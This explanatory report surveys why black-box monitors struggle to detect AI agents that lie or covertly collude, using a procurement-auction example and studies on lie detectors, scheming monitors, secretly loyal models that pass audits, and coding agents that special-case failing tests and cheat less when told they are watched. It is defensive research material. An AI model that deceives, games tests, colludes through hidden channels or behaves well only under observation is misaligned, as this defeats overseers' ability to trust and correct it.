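# Limits of black-box detection of deceptive and secretly coordinating AI agents

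## What a black-box monitor sees and how its success is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send messages, query databases and place orders as well as write text. Firms have begun to let agents deal with one another, and it is not obvious how anyone would notice if one lied or if several secretly worked together. A black-box monitor is a detector, often another language model, meant to detect this behavior from an agent's outputs and actions. It cannot see the agent's weights (the numbers fixed in training), its activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs) or its private instructions.

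Suppose a hospital buys surgical gloves through an online procurement platform. Five suppliers each send an agent to bid, and the lowest bid wins. Two of the agents have agreed which of them will win this month, so the other deliberately bids a little too high. Both bids look defensible. The agent that bid high mentions freight costs, which really did go up. The hospital pays more than it would have if all five had competed, and nobody who reads either bid alone could say why. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) starts from a similar auction, in which no agent breaks its own firm's rules and no single transcript incriminates anyone.

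AI agents already handle one side of some commercial negotiations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate within set limits with Walmart's suppliers, who still use human negotiators.

### Four levels of access

What the platform can find out depends on which records it holds. It has at least the messages, meaning the text of the bids and whatever the agents write to each other.

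The full trace also includes messages, tool calls, their results and their timing. In the glove auction, it might show that one agent looked up past winning prices and that a rival's bid arrived four seconds later. But a trace contains only what somebody decided to log. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that platforms record messages with their timestamps and routing, actions such as bids and prices, and every read or write of an agent's memory. A procurement platform can record most of this, but a supplier's agent may well keep its memory on the supplier's own servers.

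With replay, the monitor also has the prompts that each agent received and can rerun the same model on them with one element changed to see whether the action changes. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses replay to look for hidden messages. The method does not need the model's weights, but it does need the complete prompt, including the agent's private instructions. Replay therefore barely counts as black-box monitoring, and the hospital could not do it without the suppliers' help.

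The last level is the model's internals, which a monitor can examine with a white-box probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier collusion detectors, all of which use only outputs or behaviour.

Levels of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but writers define them differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts system prompts and tool-call traces as grey-box evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, and sometimes lets a black-box evaluator see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Specifying which records the monitor has is safer than relying on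 these names. In practice, access may not fit neatly into one level. An investigator may have the logs but no system prompts, or the weights but no training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical incident to show how much an investigator's access matters. A financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot examine the model. The model's provider can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. A regulator has only the harmful outputs and must experiment on a substitute model, so its conclusion deserves less confidence than the firm's or the provider's.

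### Why a firm cannot inspect another firm's agents

If the hospital asks the suppliers for more information, they have good reasons to refuse, since an agent's instructions may contain the lowest price its firm will accept. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists data privacy and intellectual property protection as benefits of keeping agents opaque to each other. Agent2Agent, a standard for delegating work between agents, has this opacity built in. Google released it in 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a client gets a task number, the states the task passes through and a card describing the other agent. It cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

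Even if firms were willing to share their data, a monitor would not see everything. Reid and colleagues point out that each firm's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary and are not connected unless somebody builds the infrastructure. A supplier that rents its model from a developer also has no activations to share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even professional auditors from outside leading AI companies depend on the developer's discretion for access to its models, and often can only send inputs and read outputs. A monitor working between firms will therefore probably have messages and some of the trace, but will have replay only if a contract requires it.

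### Deception, covert coordination and honest error

Suppose a supplier's agent writes that it can deliver 4,000 boxes by the deadline, and the boxes do not arrive in time. If its stock query returned 400 and it claimed 4,000 anyway, that would be deception, which means behaviour that leads others to believe something the agent represents as false. If the agent took "deadline" to mean the day the boxes leave the warehouse, while the hospital meant the day they reach the ward, that would be an honest error. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch, where two firms share a field name but attach different meanings to it.

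The message is identical in both cases. What an agent "represents" is internal to it, so a black-box monitor has to infer it from what the agent read, wrote and did. A monitor with only the messages can establish only that the claim turned out to be false. Access to the tool results helps somewhat, because only one trace contains a stock figure that contradicts the claim. Even that figure is not conclusive, since language models do garble numbers. A string of errors that all favour the same supplier would be much better evidence than one.

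Covert coordination is two or more agents acting together against the interests of others while hiding that they do so. The agents can do this without saying anything false. The remark about freight costs was true, so a detector built to catch lies would find nothing in it. The definition also requires that the agents hide their coordination. Two suppliers who tell the hospital that they are bidding jointly are coordinating, but not covertly, and the hospital can turn them down.

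### Three routes to coordination

Denamganaï divides collusion between agents into three kinds, and Reid and colleagues use nearly the same division. Agents can agree in plain words. They can use a covert channel, passing information inside traffic that looks ordinary to everyone but the intended partner. They can also collude without sending any relevant messages, because their incentives already align.

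When agents agree in plain words, the agreement appears in their messages, and Reid and colleagues rate this the easiest kind of coordination to detect. They warn that training agents to stop setting off the message monitor also gives them an incentive to coordinate by other means.

Agents may communicate covertly without writing anything that looks suspicious. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) acknowledges that a monitor which reads only the conversation can in principle always be fooled, though information theory implies that the difficulty of fooling it depends on how much the agents need to say. The partner's behaviour is better evidence. If a message carries a hidden instruction, the partner's next bid should depend on the message in a way that an uninvolved agent's bid would not. A replay test checks for this dependence.

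When agents coordinate through incentives, a monitor can observe only the outcomes. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no way to communicate, so a monitor would have had only prices to examine.

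Bids can look competitive when a monitor examines each bidder separately, even if the bidders are colluding. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers firms that run their bidding agents on the same underlying model. The agents read the same public information and tend to err in the same direction, so their bids move together. In a simulated auction with twenty models from nineteen developers, two deployments of the same model had a correlation of 0.053 in the part of their bids that public information could not explain, compared with 0.0001 for deployments of different models. The effect is small, but the paper also shows mathematically that bids can move together, at the seller's expense, while each bidder's own record stays exactly as it would be under honest competition. In that case, a test that reads only one bidder's history flags colluders exactly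 as often as it flags honest bidders, however much data it has.

The joint pattern of bids does show the connection, but honest bidders' bids are also correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days in the market for assembling blocks of transactions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. They estimated that, to keep false alarms at 5%, a screen had to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, and a longer record did not lower that threshold. A screen in such a market would miss a correlation of 0.053.

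This last route may not count as covert coordination, since nobody has to be hiding anything and the firms may not know that their agents' bids are linked, but the hospital still overpays.

### True positives, false positives and AUROC

A monitor usually gives each case a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose testers run a monitor on 1,100 auctions that they set up themselves, so that they know which ones are rigged. These counts are invented:

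| Monitor's score | Honest auctions | Rigged auctions |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 90 | 40 |
| Low | 900 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

If only a high score raises an alarm, the monitor flags 40 of the 100 rigged auctions. Its true-positive rate, the share of guilty cases it flags, is 40%. It also flags 10 of the 1,000 honest auctions, so its false-positive rate, the share of honest cases it flags, is 1%. If a medium score also raises an alarm, the two rates become 80% and 10%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false accusation.

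A monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate are informative only together. Denamganaï had a language model read every seller's messages in simulated markets and answer whether there was collusion. It flagged all ten markets in which one member of a colluding pair openly stated its intentions, but it also flagged nine of the ten markets labelled as free of collusion. When it read only one seller's messages, it flagged none of the fifty markets in the experiment. The false-positive rate depends on the labels being right, and here they may not be. Sellers in the markets labelled as free of collusion had started to discuss price floors of their own accord, and a competition lawyer might well call that collusion.

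AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a detector scores a random guilty case above a random honest one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect ranking. The table gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of one rigged and one honest auction. The rigged auction scores higher in 75,600 pairs, and the two tie in 22,000. Adding half the ties gives 86,600 out of 100,000, an AUROC of about 0.87.

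Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many rigged auctions they catch at a low false-positive rate. A second monitor might give honest auctions the same scores as the first, but put 5 of the rigged ones in the high band, 79 in the medium band and 16 in the low band. Its AUROC is also about 0.87, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches 5 rigged auctions, while the first monitor catches 40. Ghanem therefore treats the operating point as more important than AUROC and proposes reporting the true-positive rate at fixed false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. When rigged auctions are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

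### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for two things. One is setting the alarm threshold on honest runs. Testers score auctions they know to be honest and place the threshold so that only a chosen share of the scores lies above it. With 1,000 honest runs and a target of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Ghanem sets the threshold of a proposed detector this way.

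The procedure works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that future honest auctions will resemble the ones in the test. If the suppliers switch to a new model that words its bids differently, the false-positive rate may rise from 1% to 5% without any indication from the monitor. A low target false-positive rate also requires many honest runs. With a target of 0.1% and 1,000 runs, the threshold depends on only the one or two highest scores. Setting the threshold on honest runs also does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of rigged auctions.

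A monitor is calibrated in the other sense if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each of 50 auctions an 80% chance of being rigged, about 40 should turn out to be rigged. In the rest of this report, "calibration" on its own has this meaning.

A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. If a monitor assigned a 9% probability of rigging to each of the 1,100 auctions in the table, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them are rigged, but it wouldn't help the hospital identify which ones. Conversely, halving all of a good monitor's probabilities along with its alarm threshold would leave its alarms and AUROC unchanged but make all the probabilities wrong. The right level of confidence also depends on how common rigging is. If a piece of evidence justifies 80% confidence where one auction in eleven is rigged, as in the table, the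 same evidence justifies about 4% where one in a thousand is rigged.

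## What behaviour reveals about a single deceptive agent

The supplier's agent that promised 4,000 boxes of gloves and did not deliver them in time may have lied or misunderstood the deadline. A monitor that cannot look inside the model has three ways to find out which: question the agent, have another model read the conversation, or have another model score what the agent did with its tools. All three have caught deception in experiments. They fail when the monitor's input would be the same whether the agent was lying or honest, even if the monitor is a very capable model.

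### Questioning the suspect

Pacchiardi and colleagues published an early questioning method in 2023. After the suspect model made a statement, they asked it unrelated yes-or-no questions. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer and fed those numbers into a logistic classifier, a simple formula that weighs its inputs and returns the probability of a lie. The method is attractive because the questioner doesn't need to know whether the original statement was true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the method reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal and showed promise on lies unlike those in its training data.

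A buyer would struggle to use this method on another firm's agent. The agent has to answer a series of odd questions, and its operator has to provide the probabilities behind the answers, but the hospital receives only text.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a classifier of this type alongside three other detectors. They first had 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, lie about trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The test set contained about 5,000 answers, given under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. All four detectors did better on more capable models, which is mildly encouraging because one might have expected those models to be better liars.

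They then trained 13 models to lie, starting from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Each had a hidden habit that it denied when asked. One, for example, deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and another invented academic citations about AI safety. When the original Qwen models lied on instruction, the detectors that did not read the model's reasoning had scored a balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On the 13 trained models, the follow-up classifier and an older white-box probe fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

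One plausible reason is that a model told to lie still has that instruction in its prompt when it answers the follow-up questions, while a model trained to lie does not. Cooney and colleagues worry most about capable models that picked up a hidden goal in training, so the second result matters more to them. The hospital should care about both, because a supplier that wants its agent to bluff may simply tell it to.

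A more direct approach is to ask the suspect how likely its own answer is to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate this likelihood on a ten-step scale (belief) and also rate how firmly they could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). The two ratings should be close for a sincere speaker, but a liar may be ready to defend an answer it rates as probably false.

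The main tests used Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench and 334 items from MASK. Both sets use pressure or conflicting incentives to tempt a model to mislead, without telling it to. GPT-5-Nano read the reasoning and the answer, then labelled each response as deceptive or not. Low belief identified Qwen's deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.88 on DeceptionBench and 0.86 on MASK, compared with 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Low commitment was a weaker indicator, at 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen. The highest figure in the paper, 0.99, comes from pooling runs under different instructions, some of which required a false answer, so it may partly reflect the differences between those instructions.

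Instructing Qwen to sound as certain as possible raised its average commitment to its deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85 on one set of scenarios, while its average belief in them stayed below 0.08. Human readers seem to respond to commitment. Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, and in 78% of comparisons the annotators said they would sooner follow the more committed one. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence of honesty, and asking separately whether the answer is true gives somewhat better evidence.

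The clue disappeared in some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared in the prompt. Two of these, built on Gemma and Qwen, had an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. For the Qwen version, every confidence measure had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56. Asad and colleagues suggest that these models behave as though they believe the false answer. If so, the answers are not deception, since the model represents them as true, but they still misinform the user.

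Asking an agent what it believes would probably work less well on a supplier's agent, because the supplier gains from the lie and controls the agent's instructions. The models in the main tests had little reason to misreport their beliefs.

### Reading the transcript

In the second method, a judge model reads the conversation, sometimes along with the suspect's written reasoning, and returns a verdict or a score. The suspect does not have to cooperate. The judge can catch a lie if it contradicts the conversation or something the judge knows. Whether it does depends largely on what the lie is about.

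Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to cover more kinds of lie than earlier tests had. It contains lies that open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) produced themselves, and it sorts them by the model's reason for lying and by the subject of the lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe four of its datasets:

- The model tries, on instruction, to convince the user of something false about itself, such as whether it is a human or an AI.
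- The model answers multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity in a harmful context, and picks an answer that it believes to be wrong.
- Somebody asks the model whether it knows how to carry out a hazardous task, and it falsely says no.
- The model has learned the user's gender in training and denies knowing it.

A reader may be able to detect the first two. The instruction to mislead may be in the transcript, and a reader who knows biology can see that a multiple-choice answer is wrong, though not that the model knew better. The last two give the reader nothing to check, because an honest model that lacked the knowledge would write the same denial. In general, a reader cannot tell from a transcript whether a model is lying about what it knows or intends unless something else in the transcript conflicts with the lie. One example is a supplier's agent that misstates the lowest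 price its firm will accept.

Cooney and colleagues report that follow-up classifiers and white-box probes both performed near chance in many settings on *Liars' Bench*. Moustafa and colleagues add that detectors failed particularly often when the lie could not be inferred from the transcript alone.

One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained shows how much written reasoning can help in detecting deception. They asked it to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery. It reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. When they asked it outright whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. That denial looks honest on its own, though someone who read both conversations without the reasoning might still have noticed the feminine endings. A judge that read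 the reasoning scored a balanced accuracy of 0.82 across the trained liars, well ahead of the other detectors.

The 0.82 is probably too high. To show that a model was lying, Cooney and colleagues needed evidence that it believed the opposite of what it said, and they took that evidence from its written reasoning. The only liars in their test set are therefore models whose reasoning reveals the lie. Some version of this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some earlier results may therefore be due to answers wrongly labelled as lies.

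Researchers also disagree about whether role-play counts as lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues count a model that plays a flat-earther as lying, because its ordinary assistant persona would say that the Earth is round. Cooney and colleagues allow that such a model may have sincerely adopted the false belief.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not have this goal, with 95% probability". They still think detectors could be useful as one of several tools in an audit, where a moderate signal is enough to prompt a closer look.

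### Scoring tool calls and their results

The third method is based on what the agent did. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors to detect scheming, in which an agent appears to cooperate while covertly pursuing goals that its users would object to. "Constitutional" refers to a written description of the behaviour, which language models use to generate examples.

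Each monitor is a prompted language model that reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, then gives the run a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning from the input, because written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision and future models may not write any.

Since real examples of scheming are rare, Storf and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic runs, half of them scheming. For 1,000 of the runs, a single model wrote the whole run and revised it to look more realistic. For the other 1,000, one model played the agent and another simulated its tools. A filter then checked that the runs meant to show scheming did so. They gave the filter a description of what the agent was supposed to be doing, because a filter with only the monitor's view would have thrown out the cases that the monitor tends to miss. They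 then tried 15 prompts on each of three models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept the combinations that did best.

The test consisted of 7,500 runs in which agents used real tools in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). In half of them the agent had a secret second task, such as forwarding sensitive emails while it scheduled a meeting, and a program confirmed that the agent had carried it out. The score was a partial AUROC, here the average true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1, because a random monitor's true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate, which averages 0.1 over that range.

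The best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866, depending on which synthetic data Storf and colleagues used to choose them. That is a good result for monitors chosen without any runs from the test environments. But an average over this range of false-positive rates does not show how many schemers a monitor catches at a rate of 1%.

Further work on the monitors barely helped. With one exception, rewriting the best prompts by hand or by automatic search gave no significant gain, and it sometimes made the monitors worse. A monitor chosen using 1,000 runs from the test environments themselves reached only 0.81, so unrealistic training data cannot fully explain the monitors' limited performance. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6, an open model, worked no better than choosing a good prompt for it. Storf and colleagues suspect a broader limitation of black-box monitoring, but they have not ruled out that better data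 or more extensive fine-tuning would improve the monitors.

The errors they describe are consistent with that suspicion. Monitors often caught agents that told the user one thing and did another with their tools, but they often missed harmful actions that came with a plausible technical reason or looked like excessive helpfulness. In those cases, the tool calls were about as consistent with an honest agent as with a dishonest one.

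Detection may be harder in real deployments than in this test. The secret tasks were deliberately egregious, and Storf and colleagues left out the roughly 49% of runs in which the agent received a secret task but did not complete it. The results therefore don't show how often the monitors would notice a failed attempt, or something milder such as an inflated stock figure.

### The same words with different facts behind them

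In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) test what a judge can learn from an agent's words alone. Their company, Evolutionairy AI, is proposing a system that determines, before anyone releases payment, whether an agent has done the job it was hired for. The cases are synthetic and the company has an interest in the outcome, but the experiment's design is simple enough to assess on its merits.

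Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral acted as judges, reading an agent's report that it had completed a task and deciding whether payment should go ahead. The 180 cases included 30 matched pairs of honest and deceptive reports, with the same task, fix and wording in each pair, so that only the facts hidden from the judges differed. No judge approved payment more often for the honest reports than for the deceptive ones, and several approved it slightly more often for the deceptive ones.

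No judge could have done better except by luck, even with a larger model or a better prompt. A judge's score depends on the text it reads, so if honest and deceptive cases contain the same text, their scores have the same distribution. Any threshold then flags the same share of each, so the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate and the AUROC is 0.5.

When the agent offered only its own word as evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 96.7% of the defective work and Mistral Large approved 86.7%. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) rejected all of it, but they also rejected all of the matching honest cases. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 0.5, the same as that of a judge that approves everything. Scoring only the deceptive cases would have hidden this failure to distinguish honest work from deceptive work.

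Refusing unsupported claims can still be a sensible policy, and the hospital may well decide never to pay on an agent's word alone. But it would then turn away honest suppliers too, and it still wouldn't know which supplier lied. Across the test, the four strict judges approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work.

The judges did much better with better evidence, and all nine caught every defect when the case included a log that named the failing tests. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan use this in their proposed system, which releases payment only when the verdict rests on evidence of a required strength. When the evidence is weaker, the system refuses every payment, which they acknowledge is not detection.

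### Checking claims against a record the agent cannot edit

To tell the twins apart, a monitor needs information from outside the agent's own account. For the gloves, this could be a stock count that the warehouse system signs and the supplier's agent cannot alter. The count would be 400 in one case and 4,000 in the other.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested coding agents on impossible tasks. The visible tests contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them and every pass was a cheat. The agent worked in a sealed container. The host computer outside it kept a signed log of every tool call and re-ran the tests on a copy of the finished work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Each time, the agent had written its code to treat the failing test as a special case.

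Fixed rules that searched the record for signs of cheating caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a judge model that read the same record caught all 55. Each method wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Ghosh concludes that the record is evidence for a judge and cannot replace the judge.

The judge also caught all 55 cheats from the agent's final report alone, because the agents confessed. When Ghosh asked for the report, the agent named its special case every time, though Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats before then. If the agents had lied convincingly in the report, a judge with nothing else to go on would have been no better off than the judges in the twins experiment, so the two results are consistent.

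Judging an agent by its actions alone can also mislead. In a pilot with a small model, a label based only on the host's record marked nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and openly reported doing so, which may be bad work but isn't deception.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to existing benchmarks by re-running the benchmark's own grader on the agent's saved output and comparing the result with what the agent claimed. On 108 professional tasks, all five agent configurations tested made some false claims of success. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) survived all four of the paper's checks. The agents were not necessarily dishonest in the other 77%, because a pass could also fail if nobody could reproduce the grade, if the answer had no traceable calculation behind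 it, or if the agent got a different result on another attempt. The paper points out that even a confirmed false claim does not show that the agent knew it was false.

They chose to re-run the grader partly because of a study by Advani and colleagues (2026), which tested judge models on detecting false claims of success. No version of the judge had an AUROC above 0.65, and the judges tended to trust confident language, much as the human annotators did in the confidence experiment.

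The hospital can check only some claims against external records. It can check a delivery against a warehouse receipt and a freight cost against a carrier's invoice, but no such record exists for the lowest price a supplier would have accepted.

### Deception that stays silent during testing

All these methods work only if the agent does something deceptive while it is being monitored. But an agent may behave well in every test and misbehave only in rare circumstances.

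*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied models with a secret loyalty, which covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group and otherwise behave normally. Lamerton and Roger used Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and made each loyal to one politician. In about 70% of test conversations where a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet this condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

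Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five static techniques, in which the prompts are fixed in advance. The auditor asked the model directly about its loyalties, supplied the first words of its reply, supplied the start of a private planning note, had it continue raw text outside the chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, they ran ten prompts three times each, which gave 30 responses per model at each level of auditor knowledge. They checked by hand every response that a judge model had flagged.

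| Level | What the auditor knew | Verified detections per technique |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's identity | 0–17% |

The best result, 17%, was 5 responses out of 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

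Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them. They ran 20 audits per model at each level. At the first three levels, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the originals, and a manual reading of the conversations found no loyal behaviour to detect.

At a fifth level, the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, without loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. Even an auditor who knows both therefore needs a comparison. Lamerton and Roger provided one by substituting other politicians in the static audit of the 7-billion-parameter model. The detection rate was 18% for the politician the model was loyal to and 4% to 8% for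 the others.

The zeros in the table come from small samples. A technique that succeeds 9% of the time would have about a 1 in 17 chance of failing 30 times in a row. The models are also small and fairly old. Even so, the zero at level 3 is striking because the auditor knew what activates the loyalty and could not bring it out. Presumably, the right kind of conversation also has to involve the right politician.

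An auditor could in principle try every combination of politician and condition. With 100 of each, that means 10,000 combinations, or 200,000 conversations at 20 per combination. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search impractical for this reason and suggest narrowing the list by asking who would plausibly want such a model.

### How many tests a rare trigger needs

Random testing can easily miss a behaviour that few prompts trigger. If a fraction q of prompts trigger the behaviour, n independent random prompts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, the chance that 1,000 tests find it is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%.

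| Number of tests | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If q is 0.0001, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger. Once in use, the same agent might answer a million prompts, and it would then meet the trigger about 100 times.

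The formula assumes that the behaviour appears every time the trigger does and that the monitor always recognises it. If the agent acts on 70% of triggers, roughly as the loyal models did, and the monitor catches 80% of those acts, the effective q falls to 0.000056 and the chance of catching the agent in 1,000 tests is about 5%.

Tests that find nothing still limit how common the behaviour can be. If a monitor that would recognise the behaviour finds none across 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it occurs on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts. Over a million prompts, that still allows nearly 3,000 incidents.

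Knowing where to look helps far more than running more random tests. A tester who suspects that an agent misbehaves only in auctions for surgical supplies can limit the tests to those auctions. If this raises the share of prompts that trigger the misbehaviour from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the tester needs 300 tests for a 95% chance of finding it, instead of about 30,000.

### When an agent recognises a test

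The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise tests and behaves well in them, q is zero in testing, whatever its value in use, and no number of tests will reveal the behaviour.

Ghosh's experiments give some evidence that telling an agent it is being watched can change its behaviour. On the same 60 impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times under the ordinary prompt and 8 times when the prompt added that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript. Its performance on the possible versions of the tasks did not change. A tester who announced the review would have measured a cheating rate of 13%, while an operator who did not announce one would face 37%.

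This doesn't establish that Sonnet was trying to avoid getting caught. An instruction not to write special cases for the tests, with no mention of monitoring, cut the cheating further, to 1 task in 60. The review notice may have worked mainly by reminding the model what the user wanted. When Ghosh offered the agent a channel that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded, none of the four remaining cases of cheating took place there. Sonnet remarked that the task looked like a test in only 1 of 570 transcripts without the notice, but it may have suspected this more often, since the transcripts did not include its hidden reasoning.

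An operator can reduce the difference between an agent's behaviour in testing and in use by monitoring it the same way in both and telling it the same thing about the monitoring. If being told makes the agent behave better, the benefit lasts as long as the monitoring continues. This does not help if the agent recognises a test from the task itself, for example because the suppliers in an auction are implausible or a hospital does not exist.

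## Detecting covert coordination from messages, outcomes and replayed decisions

When two suppliers' agents take turns winning the glove auction, neither has to lie, so a monitor that checks one agent at a time may clear both. Evidence has to come from how the agents behave towards each other. A monitor can examine their messages, whether their bids move together, who benefits, or how one agent reacts when somebody edits the other's messages to it. Some of these methods work when agents agree in plain words, and others work when agents use a covert channel or simply have aligned incentives.

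### Reading the messages

The simplest detector is a language model that reads the agents' messages to one another and returns a verdict or a score. It needs only those messages and works best when the agents say what they are doing.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used such a judge in a framework for auditing teams of agents. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation under three prompts, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion), and the final score was the average. One prompt asked whether collusion occurred, a second whether agents tried to tamper with other agents' decisions, and the third whether they planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate.

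Three people then rated 36 of the transcripts without knowing which experiment each came from. Nakamura and colleagues compared both the judge and one rater with the consensus of the other two raters. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On the three prompts, the judge averaged 0.63, 0.42 and 0.57, and the human raters averaged 0.67, 0.66 and 0.53. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the judge may well be worse than a person at spotting attempts to tamper with decisions.

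Agreement with human readers is also a limited test of the judge. It suggests that it reads a conversation much as a person would, but a person could miss an arrangement that the agents never mention.

A message monitor can also raise false alarms, because honest agents sometimes sound like colluders. In Denamganaï's simulated markets, Claude Haiku 5.5 served as the monitor, judging each market five times and taking the majority verdict. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 35 of the 40 markets with a colluding pair, but it also flagged nine in ten of the markets labelled as free of collusion, a slightly larger share. An alarm was therefore no evidence that a market contained a colluding pair, and the monitor never named the right pair.

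When the monitor read only one seller's messages, it raised no alarm, even in the twenty markets where that seller openly announced how it would set its price. An announcement by one seller doesn't look like coordination unless the monitor has evidence that someone else is acting on it.

Monitors may also miss agents that have not yet found a partner. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that monitors limited to a 5% false-positive rate missed most cases in which agents found a partner, in most of the set-ups tested.

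A better judge could presumably reduce some of these errors, but it could not help where the messages are the same in honest and rigged markets. Denamganaï created this situation deliberately by having a script write one seller's remarks. The script chose remarks in the same way whether or not another seller had been told to read a code in them, so any monitor that saw only those remarks had to guess.

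### Testing whether one agent's bids predict another's

Agents' actions may reveal collusion even when their messages do not. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, proposed measuring the mutual information between agents' actions, and found that it was a good indicator of collusion in competitive games that forbid players to share information.

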